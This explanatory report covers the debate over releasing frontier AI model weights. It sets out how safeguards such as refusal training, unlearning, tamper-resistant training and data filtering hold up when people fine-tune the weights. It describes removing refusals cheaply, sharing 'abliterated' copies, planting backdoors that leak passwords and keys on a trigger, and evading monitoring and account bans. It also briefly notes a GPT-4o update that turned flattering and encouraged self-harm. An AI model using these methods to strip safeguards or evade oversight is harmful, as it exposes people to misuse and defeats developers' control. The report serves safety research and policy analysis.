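# Open release of frontier AI models: the technical questions behind the policy debate

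## What it means to release a model's weights, and the argument about it

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people can use the model only through a service. Models of both kinds are now near the frontier, the highest capability that any existing model has reached. Companies, researchers and governments disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of the most powerful models. Some of that disagreement is about values, but much of it is factual and concerns whether safeguards still work once strangers can alter a model, and how much an altered model would add to the tools people already have.

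### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model is in effect a very long calculation. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for every possible next token. A computer picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The architecture specifies which additions and multiplications to do and in what order, and the weights, also called parameters, are the numbers used in them. A small model has a few billion weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has about 2.8 trillion, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. At two bytes each, they take up about 5.6 terabytes. Anyone with the weights and the published architecture has enough to run the model.

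Training starts from random weights. The developer feeds in text, measures how poorly the model predicted each next token, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Writing w for the whole set of weights, the error on a text is

loss(w) = − Σ log p(next token | tokens before it; w)

and each step of training replaces w with w − η·∇loss(w). Here ∇loss(w) is the list of slopes that tells how the error changes with each weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The first and by far the longest stage, pretraining, runs over trillions of tokens. Models acquire most of their core knowledge there, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), and once it is in the weights it is hard to remove.

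Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller set of data. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines certain requests, at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining. Others can use the same procedure on a published model. A hospital can fine-tune it on its own records, and someone else can fine-tune it on examples of compliance with requests that the developer taught it to decline. The model's tendency to refuse is stored in the same trillions of numbers as its knowledge of chemistry. This helps the case for release because nobody can delete the refusals like a file, but it also weakens the case because nobody can lock them in place.

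### Using a model and holding it

A closed model's user sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back. The developer sees the request, can decline to answer it, and can close the account or change the model overnight. None of this has to happen with an open-weight model. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper. He says some companies control every interaction you have with the helper, while other helpers "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

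Running a model from its released weights requires suitable hardware. Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters launched on 1 December 2026, needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre processors in its most compressed version and sixteen in its full version, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. Households don't have such machines, but a company, a university or a government can buy or rent one. Much smaller open-weight models run on a single desktop graphics card.

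A developer can offer the same model both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. Amazon sells access to Ergo through its cloud service and has also put the weights on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Any checks Amazon applies on its own service therefore affect only the people who use that service. Ergo's weights come with a licence that lets anyone run, fine-tune, modify and redistribute the model, even commercially, as long as they keep to an acceptable-use policy, as Shivam reports in *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* (2026). According to Metro Libre, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro requires a company to sign a separate agreement if it sells the model to others as a service and takes in more than 20 million dollars a year. Such terms matter to firms with something to lose in court, but nothing in the files enforces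 them.

### Open weights, open source and the options between

Journalists and companies often call such models "open source", which in software means that the human-readable code is public and that anyone may use, study, change and share it. People can't read weights the way they read code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, issued a definition for AI in 2024. It requires developers to release the code for preparing the data and for training and running the model. They must also describe the training data in enough detail for others to recreate the model, but need not always release the data. Few developers release this much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the required description of the data.

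A developer who releases only a model's weights accepts most of the risk of misuse that comes with openness but provides only part of the benefit to research. Someone who wants to run or alter the model needs the weights but not the training data. A researcher studying why the model behaves as it does, or an auditor looking for bias in its sources, may badly need the data too.

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a range. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, and its examples show how developers first released each system, through 2022.

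| Level of access | What people outside the developer get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected outputs | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More and more over a set period | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | A chat window or web page | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | A programming interface, sometimes with fine-tuning on the developer's servers | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
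| Downloadable | The weights, usually without the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM |

As access widens, outside researchers can examine a system more thoroughly and the developer can control it less. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that people loosely use "open source" for both of the last two rows, provided anyone can download the files. A staged release moves through several levels of access, so it doesn't fit in a single row. The developer gives access to successively larger groups before publishing the weights, or instead of publishing them. A developer can also restrict the download to approved people, but Solaiman considers this an unreliable technical barrier because those people can pass the files on. Leaks can also cut a staged release short. By Solaiman's account,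 the makers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, began with a hosted version and meant to release the weights later, but the weights leaked after twelve days.

Who can use a model, and for what, depends on more than its place in the table. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, which is whether a component is available and to whom, from access, which also depends on whether people have the resources to run it, the skill to operate it and a use for what it produces. A downloadable model that needs a rack of servers may reach fewer people than a closed one with a free chat window, and a friendly interface makes either kind easier to use for a malicious person with little computer skill. Still, the step from API to download is the only one in the table at which a copy of the model leaves the developer's control.

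Several companies released model weights in late 2026. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service from 23 October and published its weights in early November, the same week that the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 (PYMNTS, *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*). The other leading open-weight families are GLM from Z.ai, DeepSeek's V4 series and Alibaba's Qwen, all from China, and Amazon's Ergo, Nvidia's Nemotron, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, all from the United States. In the comparison that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro has the best open-weight score on eight of nine public tests. The result is more credible because Amazon competes with Moonshot, but the table omits DeepSeek and Qwen. A family can include both open and closed models, and Alibaba's newest large model, Qwen4-Max, is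 closed (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026).

### Safeguards in the weights and around the model

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from using a model for harm. Some safeguards are programs and procedures around the model. An input filter screens each request before it reaches the model, and an output filter screens the answer before it reaches the user. Account checks establish who the customer is. The developer can also monitor many conversations for patterns that no single request would reveal, and then ban the customer. CBS News reports that Anthropic, which makes the closed model Claude, used monitoring to find people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its other safeguards.

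A developer who publishes a model's weights can also publish filters, and Casper and colleagues think this is worth doing because many users want them. But a filter is a separate program, so anyone running the model can leave it out without knowing any machine learning. There is also no longer a central place to check accounts or monitor use.

Other safeguards are in the weights, so every copy includes them. Refusal training fine-tunes the model on examples in which it declines harmful requests. This changes how the model uses its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge intact. Data filtering happens earlier, when the developer removes hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related material from the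 training text and from the practice environments it used for reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, while trying to preserve general coding skill. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the published model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor, so if the reported results are right, filtering slowed the growth of the capability but did not reverse it.

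Cappos tells CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless". This is about right for safeguards around the model, but whether it holds for safeguards in the weights is a question for evidence. The answer may differ for trained refusals, which further training can overwrite, and missing knowledge, which someone would have to supply. Users can also get past refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model complies, but that works on closed models as well. Publication adds the ability to change the weights themselves, out of the developer's sight.

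### The case for restricting release, in six premises

People who want developers to hold back the weights of some model rarely write their argument out in full. Put in order, it depends on six claims about that model:

1. Once the weights are public, the developer can neither undo the release nor supervise what people do with the model.
2. The model's safeguards do not survive modification.
3. The weights hold dangerous capability, or someone can give it to them.
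4. That capability helps real people do serious harm.
5. The help exceeds what those people could get anyway.
6. The defensive and other benefits of release do not make up for the added harm.

If all six are true, publishing the weights does more harm than good, and the developer cannot correct the mistake afterwards. The conclusion does not specify whether the developer or the law should restrict release, or for how long.

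The claim about control is the least disputed. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. After outsiders found that an April 2025 update to the closed model GPT-4o had made it excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not withdraw its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because existing copies would keep working. The claim about supervision is more open to doubt. If a model is so large that most people use it through a few hosting companies, those companies could watch for misuse and cut customers off, but they could not stop people who can afford to run the model on their own hardware.

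How well safeguards hold up is a matter of degree. Casper and colleagues hold that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a developer can at best make the work onerous. The useful measure is tamper resistance, the amount of effort it takes to undo a safeguard by changing the weights. The premise fails for a particular model if the people of concern can't manage that effort. A safeguard that takes an afternoon on a rented processor to undo would stop almost nobody, while one that takes a research project costing millions would stop all but a few.

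A test of the published model cannot settle whether the weights hold dangerous capability. A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task, that it refused, or that the testers did not try hard enough. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, while a worst-case evaluation measures what it could do after a capable adversary has modified it. Moonshot's 81.0% describes the model as shipped. It does not measure how much of the missing skill a determined person could restore by fine-tuning on hacking data, which is why the premise includes the words "or someone can give it to them".

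A model's capability on a test also does not establish that it would cause harm in the world. A person who wants to make a weapon needs materials, equipment, practical skill and time, and a model may help only with things that were never the obstacle. The relevant quantity is what researchers call uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task because they have the model. Some harms are already happening. Altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, according to the evidence that Casper and colleagues cite. Whether a language model would help anyone start an epidemic is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

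Uplift always has a baseline, the set of tools and information against which one measures it. Compared with an empty desk, almost any model gives large uplift; compared with a search engine, a textbook and last season's open-weight models, it may give little. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to the risk that would exist without it, or

marginal risk = risk if the developer publishes − risk if the developer does not.

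The second term is never zero, because people can attack closed models just by sending them queries, as Solaiman notes, and rival developers will keep publishing. It also changes over time, because open-weight models catch up with closed ones in about four months, by Mozilla's estimate.

The final premise compares the benefits of openness with its risks, and it depends on values more than the other premises do. Openness spreads power that would otherwise gather in a few rich companies, which Solaiman places among the most prominent arguments for giving any access at all. It also lets outsiders study models. The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Defenders of computer systems can use the same files as attackers, a point that more than 70 companies emphasized in a letter of July 2026. Some also hope that open weights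 make safeguards easier to develop, though CBS News reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote days after the letter that he thought the opposite at least as likely. Whether these benefits outweigh a small chance of a very large harm is a value judgment that better measurement can't settle.

Any one of the six premises can be false even if the other five are true, and the argument against release then fails. A model may be impossible to recall and easy to strip of its refusals but unable to do anything dangerous. Or it may be dangerous but add no new risk because an equally capable model is already on thousands of hard drives. Doubts about the premises also add up. Someone who gave the first premise a probability of 0.8, and each later premise 0.8 assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all six together about 0.26. But a roughly one-in-four chance of irreversibly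 publishing something seriously harmful may still be reason enough to wait if the harm is large and waiting has few drawbacks.

The premises of the case against release have to be checked again for each model, except the premise that a developer cannot recall published files, which will hold for every release because other people can keep copies. A finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro gives an amateur no real help with a weapon would weaken the case against having published it, but would be weak evidence about a more capable successor trained on different data. A sound case for withholding a model also becomes much weaker once a competitor publishes one that is as good.

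## What a developer can no longer control after release

The first premise of the case for restriction is that a developer can neither undo a release nor supervise what people do with the model afterwards. A company that offers a closed model as a service has four main controls: it can monitor use, ban customers, patch the model and withdraw it. Once the weights are public, the developer loses nearly all of this control. Some of it passes to other companies, though, and the cost of hardware keeps many people from running the largest models.

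### Monitoring and bans

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes in unusual detail what monitoring can reveal, including five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. In May 2026, in one of these cases, an automated classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application mentioned a military research institute, so Anthropic's investigators looked further. They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude, and that routed its traffic through the United States to hide its origin.

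Anthropic does not say that these scientists meant harm. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company also concedes its cases cannot show that anyone would use the models' abilities to make a weapon. The same research can lead to a vaccine, so a single request is weak evidence of its purpose. The useful information came from the connections between accounts and from what people asked for over several weeks. In a separate sweep of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

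If the platform's operators had run an open-weight model on their own servers, its developer would have had no requests to examine. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, suggests that a developer can instead study abuse of comparable closed services, inspect modified copies posted publicly and share warnings with other companies. These indirect methods may reveal a type of misuse, but they will rarely identify the person responsible.

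Bans depend on the same central service. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. A ban stops further requests but cannot take back what a customer has already received. In another case from the company's misuse report, a consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a telephone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system runs on a language model on the agency's own premises, so Anthropic's ban ended the engineering help but left the system working. Anthropic does not name the local model, but no developer can use a ban to stop someone from running a model they have already downloaded.

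### Patches and withdrawal

OpenAI reversed the flattering GPT-4o update by changing the version on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. For gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025, the nearest equivalent would be to post a corrected version and ask people to switch. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Automated systems often download the same files repeatedly, so there were probably far fewer users than downloads, but a recall would fail if even one person kept a copy and shared it.

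The licence for gpt-oss allows anyone to copy, change and redistribute the model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a government can run it on a classified network with no outside connection and no relationship with OpenAI. Such a user gets no automatic updates and has nobody to report to.

Tse and colleagues observe that a patch for an open-weight model works only if the people who built on the model choose to install it. Most businesses have good reason to install a patch that fixes a security flaw or a bias in their product, but someone exploiting a weakness in the safeguards has good reason not to. Patches can therefore reduce accidents after release, but they do much less to prevent deliberate misuse.

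If a developer takes down the official files and the main hosts stop running the model, casual users will find it harder to get. More importantly, Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can release a closed model at any time but cannot take back one it has already published. A developer that waited needlessly can correct the mistake the next day, so releasing too early is harder to fix than releasing too late. This doesn't show that waiting is right, since delay has drawbacks of its own. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI developers emphasizes safeguards before an open release because misuse is so hard to track afterward.

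### The hardware needed to run a copy

A downloaded model is of little use to someone who cannot run it. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and stores most of them at 4 bits each, or half a byte. Taking them all at that size, the memory needed is

2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes = 1.4 terabytes

An accelerator is a processor built for this kind of calculation, and Nvidia's H200, a common one, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Ten of them would hold the 1,400 gigabytes of weights with about 10 gigabytes left over. That is too little in practice, because the machines also need working memory for the text they are processing, and more of it for every extra user. The published files are larger than 1,400 gigabytes, at about 1.56 terabytes, because they keep part of the weights at 16 bits.

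Newer accelerators have more memory. AMD has published instructions for running Kimi K3 on one machine with eight of its MI355X accelerators, which have about 2.5 terabytes in total. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for serving many customers at once, according to Thunder Compute, a company that rents out processors. Vast.ai, another rental company, offers suitable machines on demand, according to its guide to the model, *Kimi K3*.

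Even the accelerators are needed more for speed than to run the model at all. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its weights sit in separate blocks and each token passes through only a few of them. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that each step uses 16 of 896 blocks, and 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion parameters. All the weights must be within reach because the choice of blocks changes from token to token, but each step reads only about 52 gigabytes. In a Hugging Face post, *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a user therefore proposes keeping most of the model in the ordinary memory of an older server. That memory can deliver roughly 400 gigabytes a second at best, which would limit the model to about eight tokens a second. This is far too slow for a business with many customers but tolerable for a single user who is willing to wait.

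Fine-tuning all of a model's weights takes much more memory than running the model. A common method uses about sixteen bytes per parameter to store the weight, its gradient, and running averages of past gradients. For Kimi K3, that is about 45 terabytes, or the memory of more than 300 H200 GPUs. Other methods leave the published weights unchanged and train a small set of additional numbers, so they need only moderately more memory than running the model.

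These barriers are highest for the largest models, and they fall with time. Gomes notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already run compressed versions of smaller models on home computers. He also cites an estimate that the price of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs can therefore limit misuse only for a time, and the developer cannot undo the release when they fall.

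### One modified copy can serve everyone

Tse and colleagues divide the people who might exploit a release into four tiers. Ordinary users don't change the weights and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine with public software. Professional teams can fine-tune the whole model and build systems around it that carry out long tasks. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to those of the company that made the model.

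A team that removes a model's safeguards can upload the modified copy, and ordinary users can then download it like any other model. Making removal difficult therefore doesn't stop less capable users, as it would if each had to do it alone. Suppose removal costs $100,000. Few individuals would pay that, but only one team has to, and everyone else can download the result. The difficulty of removal has to be judged against the most capable group willing to share its work. That group may not intend any harm, since some people remove refusals because they find them annoying.

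People already routinely share copies of open models with the refusals removed. CBS News reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", the usual word for such copies. The count may include many versions of the same model, and it doesn't measure how capable the copies are.

A modified copy of Kimi K3 is as large as the original, however, so people who download it don't need the skill to modify the model but still need the hardware to run it. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the very largest models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. That expectation holds only until a company with suitable machines sells access to the modified copy, because ordinary users would then need neither the skill nor the hardware.

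### Hosting companies as control points

Hosting companies hold much of the remaining control. The non-profit Partnership on AI (2024) maps the chain of businesses between the developer of an open model and its users, and treats model hubs and hosting services as separate actors with their own responsibilities. Repositories such as Hugging Face and ModelScope, which distribute the files, can remove a model, require identification before a download or scan uploads. Microsoft, for example, scanned open models for malware and tampering before listing them in its catalogue, according to a May 2024 post co-written by Hiep Dang of the security company HiddenLayer.

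Inference providers run the model and sell access to it. Few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves, so these providers could in principle restore much of the supervision that its developer gave up.

Hosting providers and repositories may not enforce restrictions on released models. A customer whom one provider bans can move to another that runs the same weights, so a ban prevents misuse only on that provider's own service. The developer can set conditions in the licence but cannot see whether every provider follows them. Repositories also have a large number of models to check. Hugging Face held more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes. But its thousands of "abliterated" models are easy to find by name, so they are there more because the site allows them than because it cannot detect them. Removing them would deter casual users but do little to stop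 people who already have copies or know where else to look.

### Licences, watermarks and tracing

A licence can forbid harmful uses, but a court can act only after someone discovers the breach and identifies the person responsible. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that use restrictions on an original model do not reliably carry over to the modified versions that people upload, so someone who downloads one of these versions may never see the restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes better rules for developers and repositories, but accepts that they cannot remove all the risk without effective enforcement and technical means of detecting misuse.

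One kind of watermark could help people detect a model's output. The program that picks each token slightly favours some tokens over others, in a pattern that readers don't notice but a detector can find in a long enough text. The developer runs that program on a closed service, but users of an open-weight model run it themselves and can leave the watermark out. Researchers have tried to train the pattern into the weights instead, but fine-tuning or editing can weaken or remove it.

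Another kind identifies the model itself. A developer can train a model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt, then test a suspicious copy for that answer. Other methods compare the weights of two models to work out whether one descends from the other. According to Tse and colleagues, people can defeat these methods with some effort, but they still make anonymous misuse harder and help investigators after the fact. They work best on copies that someone has posted publicly or offers as a service. An investigator can establish that a harmful tool is based on gpt-oss, for example, without learning who is using it.

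### Altered copies

The loss of control also creates a risk for people who only want to use the original model. In a joint paper published in October 2026, described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that somebody may have modified or repackaged a model before an organisation downloads it. The altered copy may perform just as well on ordinary tasks but lack some of the original protections.

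An altered copy of a released model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. The security company ProjectDiscovery put one into a small Qwen model using a public dataset and a rented processor. When the researchers ran the altered model in a coding tool, the trigger caused it to give away the project's passwords and keys. Separately, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Both were demonstrations by researchers, so they show that the attack is possible and cheap, but not how often criminals use it.

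Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor if the tester doesn't know its trigger. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend checking a cryptographic signature first. The publisher computes a short code from the file and signs it with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that their copy is identical. If the publisher signed the original, this protects users who check the signature from altered copies. It doesn't show that the original was safe, and it doesn't stop anyone from deliberately using an altered copy.

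### How much control closed models keep

Defenders of open release reply that developers lose control of closed models too. Jailbreaks work on both kinds. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model on the company's servers. Gomes cites an experiment in which fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo this way on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, undid its safety training. He concludes that restricting the distribution of weights does not fix the more basic weakness.

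The experiment shows that a closed model's safeguards can be just as fragile, but the fine-tuned copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed on OpenAI's servers, where the company could examine the training examples, test the result and delete it. People who have downloaded a model can try to remove its safeguards as often as they like without anyone seeing, and can share whatever works.

Monitoring and bans also fail. The platform in Anthropic's biological cases used a zero data retention service, which keeps no record of what customers send, and the platform's operator regained access within days of the ban. In another case, a criminal used a stolen access key for about three weeks, so the activity appeared under the victim's account. Anthropic now keeps requests to its Fable model for 30 days to look for misuse, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A closed developer can therefore see only what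 its customer terms allow, and it loses much of its advantage over open release if it keeps no records.

Gomes adds that restriction may push people towards places with even less oversight. Much of his evidence is indirect, such as the smuggling of restricted chips and employees' use of AI tools that their companies have banned. Anthropic gives a more direct example, in which the same platform began sending more permissive models the biology requests that Claude would refuse. But another researcher in the report stayed with Claude and used only its weaker versions, because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked that kind of work. Anthropic judged the weaker versions' help to be limited and mostly clerical. The company was assessing its own safeguards, but the case suggests that imperfect control can still reduce the help a person gets.

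Partnership on AI notes that when someone discovers a problem, the provider of a closed model has more direct ways to respond, and may respond faster. Anthropic could use what it learned about the platform to look for the operator again and to change the safeguards for every customer. The developer of a downloaded model can publish a warning and improve the next release, but can't change the copies people already have.

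Theft could remove even that advantage. If someone steals a closed model's weights and posts them online, its developer is in the same position as one that published them, and a thief who keeps them private can still use the model without the developer seeing how. Good security can lower this risk, whereas publishing the weights makes the loss of control certain. The benefit of keeping a model closed therefore depends partly on how well the developer guards it. If a company would probably lose the weights within months, keeping the model closed does little more than delay the loss of control by that long.

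## Whether safeguards survive modification of the weights

The second premise of the case for restriction is that a model's safeguards do not survive modification. This is true of separate filters, which users can leave out. For safeguards in the weights, it depends on the developer's method. Refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge intact, and people can undo the training cheaply. Keeping hazardous text out of the training data has held up much better in tests, but a paper from October 2026 disputes what those tests show.

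### What refusal training changes

Refusal training fine-tunes a model until replies that decline become the most likely answers to harmful requests. Someone who then asks for harmful help gets it with probability

P(useful answer) = P(the model tries to answer) × P(the answer is right, given that it tries)

Refusal training makes a model much less likely to answer a dangerous question. It has little effect on whether an answer would be right, because nothing in the training makes the model worse at predicting the next word of a virology textbook. Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), describe the usual result of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around largely unchanged abilities.

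A person undoing refusals therefore only has to restore the model's habit of answering, not teach it any virology. That habit is much the same whatever the subject, so a little training has a large effect. The ten-example experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo is one case among many. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reviews several others and calls the removal of refusal training trivial.

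Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards unintentionally. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported this effect with ordinary, widely used datasets, though it was smaller than the effect of a deliberate attack. A likely reason is that such datasets consist mostly of requests followed by helpful answers. Each update makes helpful answers more probable and changes the same weights that produce refusals.

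A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records could weaken the model's refusals without noticing. Qi and colleagues treat this accidental loss separately from deliberate removal. A safeguard that survives ordinary customisation would be useful to the hospital even if a determined attacker could still remove it, but Premise 2 is mainly about the attacker.

### Recovery time

Comparing defences requires a measure of how hard they are to undo. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, count training updates. They define an attack by its data, the weights it trains and the rule it uses for each update. The tamper resistance of a model with released weights w is then its recovery time,

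recovery time(w) = min over attacks A of [smallest t for which expected loss(wₜ) ≤ ε]

Recovery time is the fewest updates in which any attack under consideration restores the blocked ability to a set level. Here wₜ is the weights after t updates of attack A, the loss is the model's error on the blocked task, and ε is the loss at which the ability counts as restored.

Researchers can try only some of the possible attacks, so the shortest recovery time they measure is an upper limit on the true minimum. A new attack may lower that limit, and no number of failed attacks proves that a defence is as strong as it looks.

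Recovery time also doesn't count the effort of collecting the data and preparing the model, or the hardware needed for each update, which is far greater for a model the size of Kimi K3 than for a small one. But it is useful for comparing a model with one that never learned the subject. If the first model regains a blocked ability much faster than the second acquires it, the defence hid the ability without removing it.

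### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a particular ability from a finished model. Many methods change the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer and passes to the next. Circuit breaking, for example, trains the model so that harmful text produces representations unrelated to the ones it produced before, while the representations of other text stay the same. The later layers then receive little usable information, so the model answers badly on the blocked subject.

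Circuit breaking works well as long as nobody changes the weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that it did slightly better than data filtering at lowering scores on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. But when they fine-tuned the same models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The models could not have learned hazardous biology from those articles, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

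*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for MaxEnt, which trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token of hazardous text. The blocked abilities looked weak at first, but fine-tuning on about half a million tokens mostly restored them. In the earlier studies that O'Brien and colleagues review, several hundred updates or fewer consistently undid safeguards added after pretraining. The evidence so far therefore supports premise 2 for unlearning.

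### Tamper-resistant training

Ordinary unlearning takes no account of what happens when someone trains the model further. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method, usually called TAR, that does. The developer first applies unlearning, then repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack on a copy of the model and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack recovers less. Roughly, TAR looks for weights w that make

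loss on ordinary text(w) + λ × hazardous ability(attack(w))

as small as possible. Here attack(w) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and λ sets how much resistance counts against general usefulness.

The researchers applied TAR to an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. They measured hazardous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons development, with answers that are not dangerous in themselves. The treated model scored about 25%, the same as guessing. The researchers tried 28 attacks, most of them variations on fine-tuning, and claimed that the defence resisted up to 5,000 updates, although one kind of fine-tuning in their own tests largely broke it.

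Qi and colleagues tested a revised version of the model more widely and found that it had lost much of its general ability. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and on programming problems from 54.7% to 21.1%. It often gave garbled replies to innocent questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also complied more often with harmful requests of other kinds, with the rate in one test rising from 22.2% before the treatment to 32.2% after it.

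Few developers would publish a model with these faults. The faults also make the low WMDP score harder to interpret, because a model that writes nonsense about all biology will do badly on hazardous biology too. Qi and colleagues traced part of TAR's resistance to instability at the start of fine-tuning, which suggests that the defence obstructed training without removing the knowledge. Most of the resistance disappeared when they repeated the attacks, for reasons that also apply to tests of other defences.

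### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried to avoid the problem by filtering hazardous material out of the training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The final stage of training used the last 50 billion tokens, which included more instructional and specialised text. The models had the same architecture and token count, so differences between them should come mainly from the filtering.

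The filter's first stage checked documents for key terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained few enough of these terms to go straight into the training set. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on examples labelled by experts and a language model judged the rest. Running it took 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and the whole job took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors.

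For the most strictly filtered model, the researchers discarded every document that the word list caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final one. They filtered a second model's data the same way in the main stage, but in the final stage they kept the documents that the classifier labelled harmless, so only 4.96% were removed. Both models therefore missed a good deal of harmless biology, but the researchers saw no drop in performance on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

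A model can score 46% on WMDP by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

They then fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 updates and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood this for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, which had undone circuit breaking, did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

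The attack was still small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two H200 processors and using about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run a hundred updates could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect getting the data to be harder. Making the WMDP datasets and questions, which also cover chemistry and computer security, cost more than 200,000 dollars, and text that would teach real weapons work may be much harder to obtain. But nobody has measured how good the text has to be, and only one group has to assemble it if that group then shares the retrained model.

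Filtering also fails when the user supplies the information. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from scientific abstracts, each meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and easy with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. They had learned to read and reason about biology in general and could apply that skill to a passage they had never seen. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself.

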